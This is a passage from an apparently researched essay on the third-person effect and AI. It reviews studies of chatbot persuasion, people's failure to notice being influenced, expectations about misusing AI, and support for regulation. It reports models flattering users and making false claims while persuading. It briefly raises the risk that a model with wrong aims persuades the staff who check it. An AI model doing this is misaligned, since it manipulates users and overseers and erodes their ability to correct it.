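The answers were very different when the industry's target was doctors. In *Of principles and pens*, Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001) surveyed doctors in the first two years of specialist training in internal medicine, and 105 of 117 replied. Public Citizen (2001), an advocacy group, identifies the programme as that of the University of California, San Francisco. Sixty-one per cent said that drug companies' promotions and contacts did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed that other doctors were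 unaffected. At least 45% must therefore have considered themselves unaffected without believing the same of other doctors.

Most of them are probably wrong about either themselves or their colleagues. If 61% of doctors really are immune, then the typical colleague is too, and if the typical colleague is not immune, many of the 61% are probably mistaken about themselves. Both judgments could be right only if the doctors meant that *some* of their colleagues were affected, or if trainees at this university are unusually resistant.

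The doctors did not always follow their own principles. All 13 who thought it inappropriate to accept conference lunches from drug companies had accepted them, and all 18 who objected to free pens had taken them. Even so, more than two thirds agreed that it is appropriate for medical institutions to have rules on dealings with the industry, for both trainees and senior staff. Since 61% claimed to be immune to the industry's influence, at least a quarter must have both claimed immunity and accepted such rules.

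These doctors resemble AI officials and developers' staff more than students rating advertisements do, because they are experts with something to gain and were judging their own profession. But the survey is about persuasion and comes from a single training programme.

### Predictions about whom a decision-maker will trust

These explanations also lead to untested predictions about AI. One hypothetical case is an official who knows a great deal about AI and has to decide who may use a very persuasive chatbot.

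If self-enhancement is the main reason an AI expert judges herself to be the exception, she will deny being open to influences she would be ashamed of, such as flattery, but readily admit that a chatbot has changed her mind with a good argument. She will be most confident in the area she is proudest of, which is probably chatbots, so she may trust herself more with a chatbot than with a car salesman. She may also trust colleagues whose reputations reflect on hers.

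The bias blind spot suggests that a person will trust people who agree with her. If she favours open weights, she may suspect that developers who oppose them are protecting their profits, and they may suspect her of ideology. Knowing about biases may not make her notice her own. If she has passed a vetting process, she may take rejected applicants' complaints less seriously than she should.

Someone who judges media influence by the magic bullet theory, assuming that more exposure means more influence, will worry most about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot, without counting her own hours. An AI developer's staff may use their models more than almost anyone, so by the rule they apply to the public, they should consider themselves at high risk, but they would be expected not to. Because the theory is about exposure to messages, it doesn't predict whom people will trust not to misuse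 a model.

If social distance affects these judgments, someone who works at an agency will trust her own team more than another agency, and another agency more than the public. The evidence is mixed, so this is a weaker prediction, and it may not hold if she thinks her own team uses the chatbot more than the other groups do.

Social distance predicts that an official will trust a close colleague who opposes her policy more than a stranger who supports it, while naive realism predicts the opposite. A researcher could test these predictions by asking officials to rate how far they would trust each person with a powerful chatbot.

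## Persuasion by AI: believed and actual resistance

An official who keeps a persuasive chatbot from the public but still uses it herself assumes that it would change other people's opinions, and that she would notice if it changed hers. Researchers can test both assumptions. They now know a good deal about how much chatbots change people's opinions, but less about whether people can tell when this happens.

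### What people believe about themselves

Much of the survey work on AI and the third-person effect concerns fakes rather than arguments. A *deepfake* is a video, picture or recording made or altered with AI, often to show a person doing something they never did. In 2023 Ahmed published three studies of deepfakes from the United States and Singapore. In all three, people thought deepfakes influenced others more than themselves, and they rated themselves better than others at spotting them. The third study also tested detection, and the size of the gap people saw between themselves and others did not predict how well they could tell fake from real.

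This gives people less reason to trust their confidence than Lyons's finding about false news, where most people who felt less susceptible than others were right. Ahmed also found larger gaps among people with high cognitive ability, so that ability may make people feel safer without making the feeling more reliable. The test measured detection, though, not influence. A voter can recognise a deepfake of a politician and still like the politician less after watching it.

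Other surveys cover AI more broadly. Researchers used the 2024 Taiwan Internet Survey, with 974 respondents, to study how experience with ChatGPT and knowledge of AI relate to the gap between the risks people think generative AI poses to themselves and to others. This gap is a third-person effect in the strict sense only where the risk is being persuaded or misled.

Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that people saw themselves as easily influenced too. This need not contradict Ahmed, because a person can admit to being easily influenced and still think that others are more so. In *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, people in three countries acknowledged that AI-generated content could affect them but thought others were more vulnerable.

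People may also be more modest about their ability to spot fakes than about their ability to resist arguments. There is little shame in believing a picture that nobody can tell from a real one, and people are sometimes told afterward that a picture fooled them. They get no such correction when a chatbot talks them into a new opinion. If this is right, a person could be humble about deepfakes and still overconfident about resisting persuasion in a conversation. This is only a conjecture, and the surveys also differ in their questions and samples.

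### How far chatbots move people

A group from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities has run the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchange written messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation, so the difference between the two groups shows how much the chatbot changed participants' ratings.

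Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025). The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In one experiment, talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by about nine points, three more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. In another experiment, a newer version of the same model moved people by nearly twelve points.

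Tailoring the argument to the individual made it less than half a point more persuasive on average. The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. But where the researchers' methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. A reader who expects to recognize manipulation by its flattery or sob stories might feel safe with a long list of factual claims, some of them false.

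Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants were not told whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The models still shifted participants' views 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

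The advantage seems to come from volume. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Participants also had great difficulty judging what they read. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (r = .05) with how much participants felt the other party had lied or made things up. Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

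Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of them rated the same issues. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An official may well be right that one conversation would do her little lasting harm, but her being an official would not be the reason.

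AI can influence people's actions as well as their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to promote eight real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with chats about a neutral topic.

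The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was .05 across the 15 chatbot versions in the first experiment and .18 across the eight in the second. With so few versions to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But the instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

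People who check whether they have been influenced by asking whether their opinion has changed can miss an effect on their actions. The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who already had. A supporter who signs can truthfully say that the chatbot did not change her mind, even if she would not have signed without it. Participants felt they had learned more from the versions that changed opinions most, but how much they felt they had learned was not clearly related to signing.

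The participants in all these experiments were paid volunteers. Far fewer people would spend 15 minutes discussing politics with a stranger's chatbot without being paid, so the figures show how a conversation can affect the people who have one, not how much AI is changing public opinion.

### Whether people notice

Few researchers have asked people whether an AI influenced them and then checked the answer. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, came closest to checking all of Davison's idea. They used the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. They had collected answers from ChatGPT, some for the sacrifice and some against. They randomly gave each participant one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", and then asked for the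 participant's own judgment. The analysis covers the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

The advice swayed people's judgments, and naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Participants were assigned at random to read different answers, so if they could discount the advice, the judgments they thought they would have made on their own should not have depended on which answer they read. But these imagined judgments leaned towards ChatGPT's advice about as much as the real ones did, because participants had mistaken the advice for their own opinion.

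Participants thought less well of each other. Only 67% believed the others would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. The experiment covers beliefs about oneself, beliefs about others and actual influence, and it shows that people underestimated the advice's influence on themselves. It can't show whether they were right about the others, because a yes-or-no answer about the whole group doesn't give an estimate of how many people the advice swayed that could be compared with the actual number.

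Most things people ask a chatbot are also very different from a trolley problem. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tested other decisions in two studies with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but did not affect every decision.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 120 people a cloud of moving dots and asked what percentage were moving to the right. After giving an estimate, people saw the answer of an "AI" that was in fact a simple program. One program was always accurate, one was too high by about 25 points on average, and one was erratic. People's own estimates became more accurate when they worked with the accurate program and higher when they worked with the biased one. By the researchers' measures,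 these two programs influenced people equally, but people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more.

Vanity could explain this result, since learning from a good adviser is nothing to be ashamed of, or people may not have noticed the drift. The comparison shows only that people underrated the biased program's influence relative to the accurate one's. It doesn't show how much they underrated it, or what they would have said about other people.

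The influence of writing assistants may be even harder to notice, because they don't appear to be arguing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contentious issues such as the death penalty while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (2026), the neuroscientist and writer Requarth recounts that most users did not notice the influence, most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards removed the effect. Mor Naaman, who worked on an earlier experiment with a similar result, said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*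 (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

Flattery is easier to recognise, but people who recognise it may still be influenced by it. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment in which a computer praised people's performance in a guessing game. Those who knew that the praise had nothing to do with how they had played still rated themselves and the computer more highly than people who got neutral feedback did. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, 11 recent models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. People trusted the flattering answers more and often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

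Some studies infer from people's ratings of a chatbot that they did not notice it changing their minds. This is weaker evidence, because someone might find a chatbot only mildly convincing and still know that it had changed their mind. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed examples of bad behaviour with a chatbot, which argued for leniency if they had judged an example harshly and for severity if they had judged it mildly. Their judgments moved as intended and were still different two weeks later, but they rated this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that discussed something else. Extreme judgments also tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, which could produce the same shift, though Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this explanation.

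*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with a more hopeful result. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. People did not detect the deception on their own. The two groups thought the chatbot about equally unbiased, and trust in AI rose slightly more among those it had misled. But a second conversation that disclosed the deception and rebutted each false claim brought the misled group's belief below where it had started. These corrections may have worked when explanations about the biased writing assistant did not because they were specific, although the two experiments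 differ in many other ways.

If people are this poor at noticing, their own reports can't show who is resistant. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks and then say how much their opinion had changed. People who trusted AI more, were more agreeable and extraverted, and enjoyed thinking hard reported more change. They may have changed more, or they may just have been readier to notice or admit it. The title presupposes the first explanation, but an official who reported no change would look resistant in this study even if her opinion had changed.

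### An experiment that would measure all three

No experiment seems to have measured, in the same units, how much people think AI changes their own views, how much they think it changes other people's, and how much it actually does. It would not be hard to repeat Douglas and Sutton's second study with a persuasive chatbot conversation in place of the text and a neutral one for the control group. The results would show how much of the gap between the two beliefs comes from overestimating the chatbot's effect on others and how much from underestimating its effect on oneself.

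The experiment should also include an action, such as signing a petition, because a person who is right about her opinions can still be wrong about what moved her to act. To be useful here, it would need participants from AI developers and government, who would estimate the effect on their own colleagues as well as on the public. Even then, it could only show that these participants as a group underrate their susceptibility, because nobody can observe what any one of them would have thought without the conversation.

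### People who use AI every day

Requarth describes a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals. She isn't worried about its influence, because her "mind is active". She can presumably tell when a comment gets the neuroscience wrong. Requarth replies that she could reject every suggestion and still come away thinking about different questions from the ones she started with. Similarly, an official who asks a chatbot to summarise the objections to a policy may catch the errors in the summary without noticing which objections it has led her to take seriously.

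Experience may mostly help people explain away the influence. In one experiment that Requarth cites, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. In another experiment, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but less accurate in judging how they had done.

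None of these people were AI developers or officials, and Requarth notes that nobody has followed scientists using AI in their own field to look for shifts in their thinking that they hadn't noticed. Trained people may be harder to persuade. In the contest with the debaters, the models' lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, but only by 1.6 points.

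Daily use also differs from the experiments. An ordinary assistant usually has no instructions to change its user's politics, so a working day with one may involve much less persuasion than fourteen minutes with a chatbot built to persuade. But people use assistants day after day. When Glickman and Sharot had 50 people work only with the biased program, their estimates drifted further the longer they used it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of expert persuaders that it is still unknown whether repeated political conversations have a similar cumulative effect.

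They also mention that a model with the wrong aims could try to persuade the people whose job is to check it, a risk that falls mainly on developers' staff. These people read the model's writing all day and may well feel that it doesn't affect them. Judging by the evidence from the trolley problem and the writing assistants, they would probably feel this way even if the model were influencing them.

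## Misuse of AI: what people expect of themselves and of others

A chatbot can change someone's opinion without their noticing, but misuse of AI, such as using it to break into a computer network, is usually something a person chooses to do. Most people never choose the serious kinds, so someone who says "I would not do that" is usually right, and would be even without any insight into themselves.

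Suppose one person in a hundred would use a model to commit fraud if they had the chance, and all hundred say they never would. Ninety-nine are telling the truth, but the hundredth gives the same answer, so we can't use the answers to identify that person.

The rarity of misuse also limits where the error in the self–other gap can lie. The sum used earlier for persuasion works here too:

*average gap = (expected misuse by others − actual misuse) + (actual misuse − expected misuse by self)*

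People can't put their own chance of misusing AI below zero, so on average they can't underestimate it by more than the actual rate. If the actual rate is 1%, and everyone puts their own chance at zero and other people's at 10%, the gap is ten percentage points, nine of which come from overestimating misuse by others. Douglas and Sutton found roughly the opposite for persuasion, where the gap came mostly from people misjudging themselves.

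This gap can arise without vanity. Moore and Small (2007) found that people rank themselves above others at easy tasks but below them at hard ones, partly because they know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. Not committing fraud is an easy task for most people. Someone who is certain she wouldn't commit fraud but has to guess about strangers will allow some chance that they would.

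None of this applies to misuse that is common, such as students breaking the rules on AI in coursework.

### An early study of AI use

In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked what people expected of themselves and others. They surveyed representative samples of 477 people in Britain in August 2021 and 765 in the United States in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents saw examples of AI tools that alter a person's writing, voice or appearance, such as an assistant that rewrites emails or a filter that changes someone's expression on a video call.

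The British respondents rated others as more likely than themselves to use these tools (3.73 versus 2.80 on a five-point scale). In the American study, each person answered only about themselves or only about others, so no respondent could compare the two.

| American study | Own use | Others' use |
|---|---|---|
| How likely (0–100) | 40 | 71 |
| How acceptable (0–100) | 53 | 58 |
| Rise in expected use for each extra point of acceptability | 0.78 | 0.34 |

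The last row shows that people's expectations of themselves closely followed what they found acceptable, while their expectations of others followed it much less closely. The 2023 paper concluded that people overestimate how much others use these tools and expect that use to be irresponsible. The published version, *People have different expectations for their own versus others' use* (2024), is more careful and calls the argument about responsibility "largely speculative", because the researchers had no data on what others actually did.

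The caution is justified because respondents gave their own view of what was acceptable, and they may have assumed that others had different views rather than expecting them to act against their consciences. The 31-point gap in expected use looks like firmer evidence of a mistake, since the two groups were random halves of one sample and their averages should have matched if everyone had judged correctly. But the question was "How likely are others to use such technology?", and someone might have answered 90 because *some* people were bound to use it.

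Respondents also rated other people's use as slightly more acceptable than their own, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they looked down on others. Purcell and colleagues suggest that people may hold themselves to a stricter standard to protect their reputations, or that a behaviour seems more acceptable when people think it is common.

Most of this use is not misuse. Secret use comes closest, and the British respondents found it less acceptable than open use. The Americans, who each saw only the secret or the open version, showed no significant difference in how acceptable they found the two, and they expected secret tools to be about as popular as open ones. Suspicion of people in general also does not always extend to particular people. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that readers form overly positive impressions of people from their written messages, even though AI writing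 tools are now widespread.

### What students say about themselves and each other

Schoolwork allows a better test, because researchers can compare students' beliefs about their peers with what those peers report. In *Underreporting of AI Use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but according to the University of Chicago's account, they estimated that 90% of their peers did. The two figures should be close, because the students are one another's peers.

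The researchers suspect that students are hiding their own AI use. In a separate survey of 98 undergraduates, described by The Hechinger Report, respondents said that admitting to AI use was like admitting they were "lazy" or could not do the work alone. Students may also overestimate their peers' use because they see ChatGPT open on so many laptops.

The two figures may not contradict each other. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that *the average student* uses AI. If that was the question, every respondent could truthfully say so, because the typical student does use AI when 60% of students do.

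Other surveys found smaller errors. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reported that Middlebury College students guessed, on average, that 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, while 61.6% said they used it at least occasionally. Computing students in *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), if anything, underestimated their peers' use. About 75% of them used AI for homework at least occasionally, but only half guessed that the share among their peers was that high.

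People may be less accurate when they judge a group they don't belong to. Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Are they just delegating?*, offered 236 teachers and students at German universities bonuses for guessing how often the other group used AI for tasks such as writing and coding. Their guesses were off by about one point on a five-point scale. The paper calls this an overestimate, but the calculation also counts guesses that were too low, so the average overestimate may be smaller. Teachers thought students used AI more than students said they did. Students also guessed too high, but they did so by assuming that teachers behaved like them, which is the reverse of seeing oneself as the exception.

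All of these figures are about use, which a course may well allow. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) asked computing students about misuse.

| Students at | Say they have never used AI when they were not supposed to | Say many or almost all classmates use it in ways instructors would not approve |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 25% | 80% |
| College | 66% | 53% |
| University | 51% | 59% |

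The college figures can't be used to show a self–other gap because the questions don't match. One was whether a student had *ever* broken the rules, and the other was whether "many" classmates do. If a third of a class has done something, it is fair to call that many. The high school students mostly admitted to the same misuse they suspected of their classmates. If people said "I would not do that" about this kind of misuse, it would be false for a large share of them.

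Students probably cheat with AI more than they admit. The newsletter The Cheat Sheet reports on a survey of nearly 1,400 undergraduates in Vietnam that was designed to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers. It found cheating with AI to be almost three times as common as students admit.

### Promises and circumstances

Students at Middlebury also predicted whether they would use AI under different rules. If AI were unrestricted, 52.5% said they would be likely to use it. If it were banned, 13.4% said they would be likely to use it and 72.9% said they would be unlikely to. If those predictions were accurate, a ban would greatly reduce use.

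There is some reason to doubt them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked people whether they would prefer to do various simple tasks alone or with AI, and they chose AI for 33% of the tasks. A separate group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Using AI also seemed to encourage people to use it again. Participants told to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone.

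Nobody in these experiments broke a rule. The groups were made up of different people, so the results can't show that any individual predicted wrongly. Still, people used a tool within easy reach more than the stated preferences would suggest, even for sums like 27 + 56.

Students who explain why they misuse AI mostly describe their circumstances. In *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026), about 78% of participants mentioned heavy workloads or overlapping deadlines, 37% mentioned limited checking by instructors, and 34% thought nobody would detect the misuse. These explanations may partly be excuses, but if they are even half true, a promise made at the start of term is a poor predictor of what a student will do in a week when three assignments are due.

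One participant guessed that at least 80% of the class was using AI and concluded that "if I don't, then I am the dumb one". A low opinion of other people's honesty can therefore give someone a reason to break a ban as well as a reason to support one.

### Overrated generosity and self-restraint

Psychologists found problems with such predictions long before chatbots. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked whether people who think they are kinder than their peers are wrong about themselves or about their peers. According to The Psychologist, they collected predictions about both and compared them with what people did in the real situation. In one study, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a flower at a charity sale, but the students expected only 56% of their peers to do so. When the sale took place, 43% bought one.

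Students were too optimistic about their peers by 13 points and about themselves by 40, so they weren't being unfair to other people. This qualifies the arithmetic of rare misuse, because people can be wrong about themselves by much more when the temptation is common, such as keeping one's money.

In another experiment, described by ScienceBlog (2001), students had to decide whether they or someone else would do a hard task. Many predicted that they would do it themselves, particularly when the other person was a 10-year-old girl. Most students who actually faced the choice took the easier task, and they were just as likely to leave the hard one to the girl as to another student.

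Later work by Balcetis and Dunning suggests a reason. They asked students to predict whether they or their peers would help a researcher, give to charity or cheat on a self-marked quiz. According to the psychology writer Jarrett, the students allowed for the influence of the situation when predicting other people's behaviour but not their own. An official may be making the same mistake if she says that commercial pressure would corrupt a developer but political pressure would not corrupt her.

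People also seem to rate their morality even more generously than their other qualities. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2017) had 270 people judge themselves and the average person, and tried to isolate the irrational part of their self-praise. They report that virtually everyone inflated their moral qualities, and did so more than in other areas. This inflation was not associated with self-esteem, so it is hard to explain just as a habit of people who think highly of themselves. In *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, they used economic games to test whether people who felt morally superior behaved better, and found that these people were no fairer or more trustworthy than anyone else.

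Overconfidence can also make bad behaviour more likely, by leading people to take fewer precautions. Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2009), in *The Restraint Bias*, studied people's belief in their ability to control impulses such as hunger and craving. In one experiment, they told some smokers that they had high self-control and others that they had low self-control, then let them choose how much temptation to face while watching a film. The smokers who believed they had high self-control typically chose to hold a cigarette during the film. Scientific American reports that they smoked three times as often as the others.

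The researchers also followed 55 people who had not smoked for at least three weeks. Those who claimed more impulse control made less effort to avoid temptations such as the company of smokers. The Psychologist reports that those with an inflated sense of control were more likely to have relapsed four months later.

It isn't obvious how far this extends to AI, because people don't carry out cyberattacks to satisfy a craving, and most serious misuse takes planning. The carelessness about precautions seems most likely to carry over. An engineer who is sure of her own honesty may see no point in a rule requiring a colleague to approve her access to an unrestricted model.

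### Ordinary temptation and unusual power

The temptations in these studies are small and familiar: a few dollars, a dull task, a cigarette, a late assignment. Almost nobody has faced the temptations of someone who controls a model that can break into well-defended networks, or who could copy its weights. She could behave better than the studies suggest, since people may take a grave decision more seriously than a charity sale, or worse, because the rewards are larger and fewer people can stop her.

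Research on power comes a little closer to this situation. Bendahan and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), gave some participants the power to divide money between themselves and their followers. These leaders could earn more by making decisions that left the group as a whole worse off. They did this more when they had more followers and more options. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

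*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people who cared little about being moral, but less among people for whom morality was central to their identity. If that is right, giving power to people who care about being moral could make them more careful. But the researchers relied on people's own accounts of how much morality mattered to them, and anyone seeking access to a powerful model could simply claim that it matters a great deal.

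Some findings about power have also failed to replicate. Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) reported that people who held an expansive "power pose" felt more powerful and took more risks. When Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample, the poses still made people feel more powerful but did not make them take more risks. That is a reason to be wary of using experiments that produce a brief feeling of power to draw conclusions about people who really have it. Bendahan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving their leaders control over real money, though only small sums and for a short time.

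Laboratory researchers also assign power at random, while people in government and at AI developers have usually sought their positions. They may be more public-spirited than the average participant, or they may want power more. We can't learn which from an experiment with random assignment, an applicant's assurance during screening, or a developer's statement of its intentions. Even when sincere, such assurances are predictions about how people will behave in a situation they have never been in.

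## From doubting others to supporting restrictions

According to Davison's behavioural component, people act on their belief that others are gullible or dishonest. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking people about their support for rules. Zhao analysed 39 articles in *A Systematic Review of Third-Person Effect in the Context of Misinformation* and found that the most studied consequence was support for policies, such as restrictions and media literacy programmes.

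### A large gap and a weak link

Two meta-analyses, Xu and Gonzenbach (2008) and Feng and Guo (2012), examined this link. The first found that people with a larger self–other gap tended to be more willing to act in response to a message, for example by censoring it. In *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, Altay and Acerbi describe the effect on support for censorship as "small at best".

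The gap itself is much larger. Paul and colleagues put it at r = .50. In *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024) give the averages from Sun and colleagues' meta-analysis as d = 0.86 for undesirable messages and 0.65 for ambiguous ones. Here d is the difference in standard deviations, and 0.8 is large by convention.

A weak correlation between support for restrictions and the gap in perceived influence on others and oneself doesn't prove that the gap has no effect. Suppose everybody rated a message's influence on others two points above its influence on themselves. This large gap might be the reason most people wanted the message banned, but a survey would find no correlation between the gap and support for a ban, because everybody would have the same gap. A weak correlation means that differences in the gap explain little of the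 disagreement about restrictions.

Results vary between individual studies. *Others Are More Impacted by "Fake News"!* (2026) surveyed 883 Kenyans and found more support for censorship among those who saw a larger gap between fake news's influence on others and on themselves. The 335 people Yang and Horning surveyed thought fake news influenced others more than themselves and considered it socially undesirable, but did not favour government censorship.

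Landrum and Olshansky (*Third-Person Perceptions and Calls for Censorship of Flat Earth Videos on YouTube*, 2020) showed Americans a short clip arguing that the Earth is flat. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants expected people who read the Bible literally to find it about 40 points more convincing than they did themselves. Two further studies gave mixed evidence on whether such gaps predict support for censoring YouTube. People can think a video would fool others and still prefer to leave it up, perhaps because they dislike censorship or think the mistake is harmless.

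### Why the gap alone can't explain support

Researchers usually test the link with a regression, which estimates how much support for a restriction rises or falls with each of the beliefs in the model. The simplest version uses only the gap:

*support = a + b × (others − self)*

Here "others" and "self" stand for presumed influence on others and on oneself, a is a constant, and b is the change in support for each extra point of the gap. Multiplying out the bracket gives:

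*support = a + b × others − b × self*

The model therefore assumes that the two beliefs have equal and opposite weights. A model with separate weights doesn't assume this:

*support = a + b₁ × others + b₂ × self*

Suppose support depends only on what people think of others, so that b₁ is 0.3 and b₂ is zero. If the two ratings vary equally from person to person, the gap model will give b = 0.15. This makes feeling immune look as important as doubting others, even though it has no effect on support.

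The gap model can also miss a strong effect. If people want to restrict any message they think strongly influences themselves or others, both ratings will have positive weights, and these may cancel out when one rating is subtracted from the other.

Chung and Moon (2016), in *Is the Third-Person Effect Real?*, criticised the models in earlier research on similar grounds. They estimated average effects from 13 studies with 6,414 participants and reanalysed another dataset with 692. In both analyses, presumed influence on others predicted attitudes to censorship better than the gap between presumed influence on others and on oneself.

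An earlier paper, *On the behavioral component of the third-person effect* (2008), seems to disagree. It found that the gap predicted people's willingness to act on three kinds of message, even after controlling for how much influence they thought the message had overall. This approach, called the diamond method, uses the gap and the total:

*support = a + c × (others − self) + e × (others + self)*

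But this model is equivalent to the one with separate weights, because b₁ = c + e and b₂ = e − c. In the example where only beliefs about others matter, c would still be 0.15. A positive c therefore doesn't show that feeling immune makes people want restrictions. That claim requires a negative b₂, which means that among people with the same opinion of others, those who feel safer themselves want more restriction.

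*When it affects me* (2026) illustrates the difference with a South Korean survey of 400 social media users from August 2020. Respondents rated the influence of COVID-19 misinformation on others at 3.48 out of 5 and on themselves at 2.31, a gap of more than one standard deviation. Both models can be calculated from the published correlations, though without controls such as age and education.

| Model | Weight on others | Weight on self | Variation in support explained |
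|---|---|---|---|
| Gap only | 0.14 | −0.14 | 3% |
| Separate weights | 0.24 | −0.11 | 4% |

In the second model, beliefs about others have more than twice the weight of beliefs about oneself. The weight on beliefs about oneself is still negative, so feeling immune may have contributed. Neither model explains much of the variation, even though the gap between beliefs about oneself and others is very large.

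In the Korean paper, doubts about others were clearly linked to support for regulation (b = 0.30) among people with an average view of their own susceptibility, and the average respondent disagreed that the misinformation influenced them. The link was weaker and not statistically significant among people who felt least influenced. The paper's conclusion that doubts about others lead to support only when people also feel influenced themselves therefore overstates the result. Its coefficients also imply that, among people who thought others were strongly influenced, feeling influenced oneself made almost no difference to support.

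### Deepfakes in Switzerland

The most detailed test involving AI comes from Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *Support for deepfake regulation*. In September 2023, they asked 1,361 Swiss residents to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that deepfakes influence their own opinions and those of the Swiss population. The averages were 3.53 for themselves and 4.70 for the population, a large gap (d = 0.77). Average support for banning or regulating deepfakes, measured with four questions, was 5.10 out of 7.

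Vogler and colleagues gave presumed influence on self and on others separate weights, and controlled for trust in institutions, perceived risks and several other factors. Presumed influence on others predicted support only weakly (β = 0.07). People who were one standard deviation higher on it were 0.07 standard deviations higher on support. Someone who answered 7 for the Swiss population would be only about 0.4 points more supportive than someone who answered 1. The weight on self was negative (−0.04), as the strict third-person hypothesis predicts, but not statistically significant.

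Perceived risks mattered more. The strongest predictors were perceived risks to the media (β = 0.27), such as fake news and a loss of trust in Swiss journalism, and to the economy (β = 0.25).

The estimate of 0.07 may understate how much doubts about others matter, because the model holds these risks constant. If people think deepfakes are risky because they think others will believe them, holding risk constant removes part of the effect. In the appendix, each extra point of presumed influence on others was associated with an extra 0.31 points of perceived risk for the media and 0.37 for the economy. Multiplying these by the effect of each risk on support and adding the results gives about 0.2. If the causes run in that order, adding this to the 0.07 makes the total effect nearly four times as large, though still modest. But people may instead start by thinking deepfakes are dangerous and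 infer that deepfakes must influence the public.

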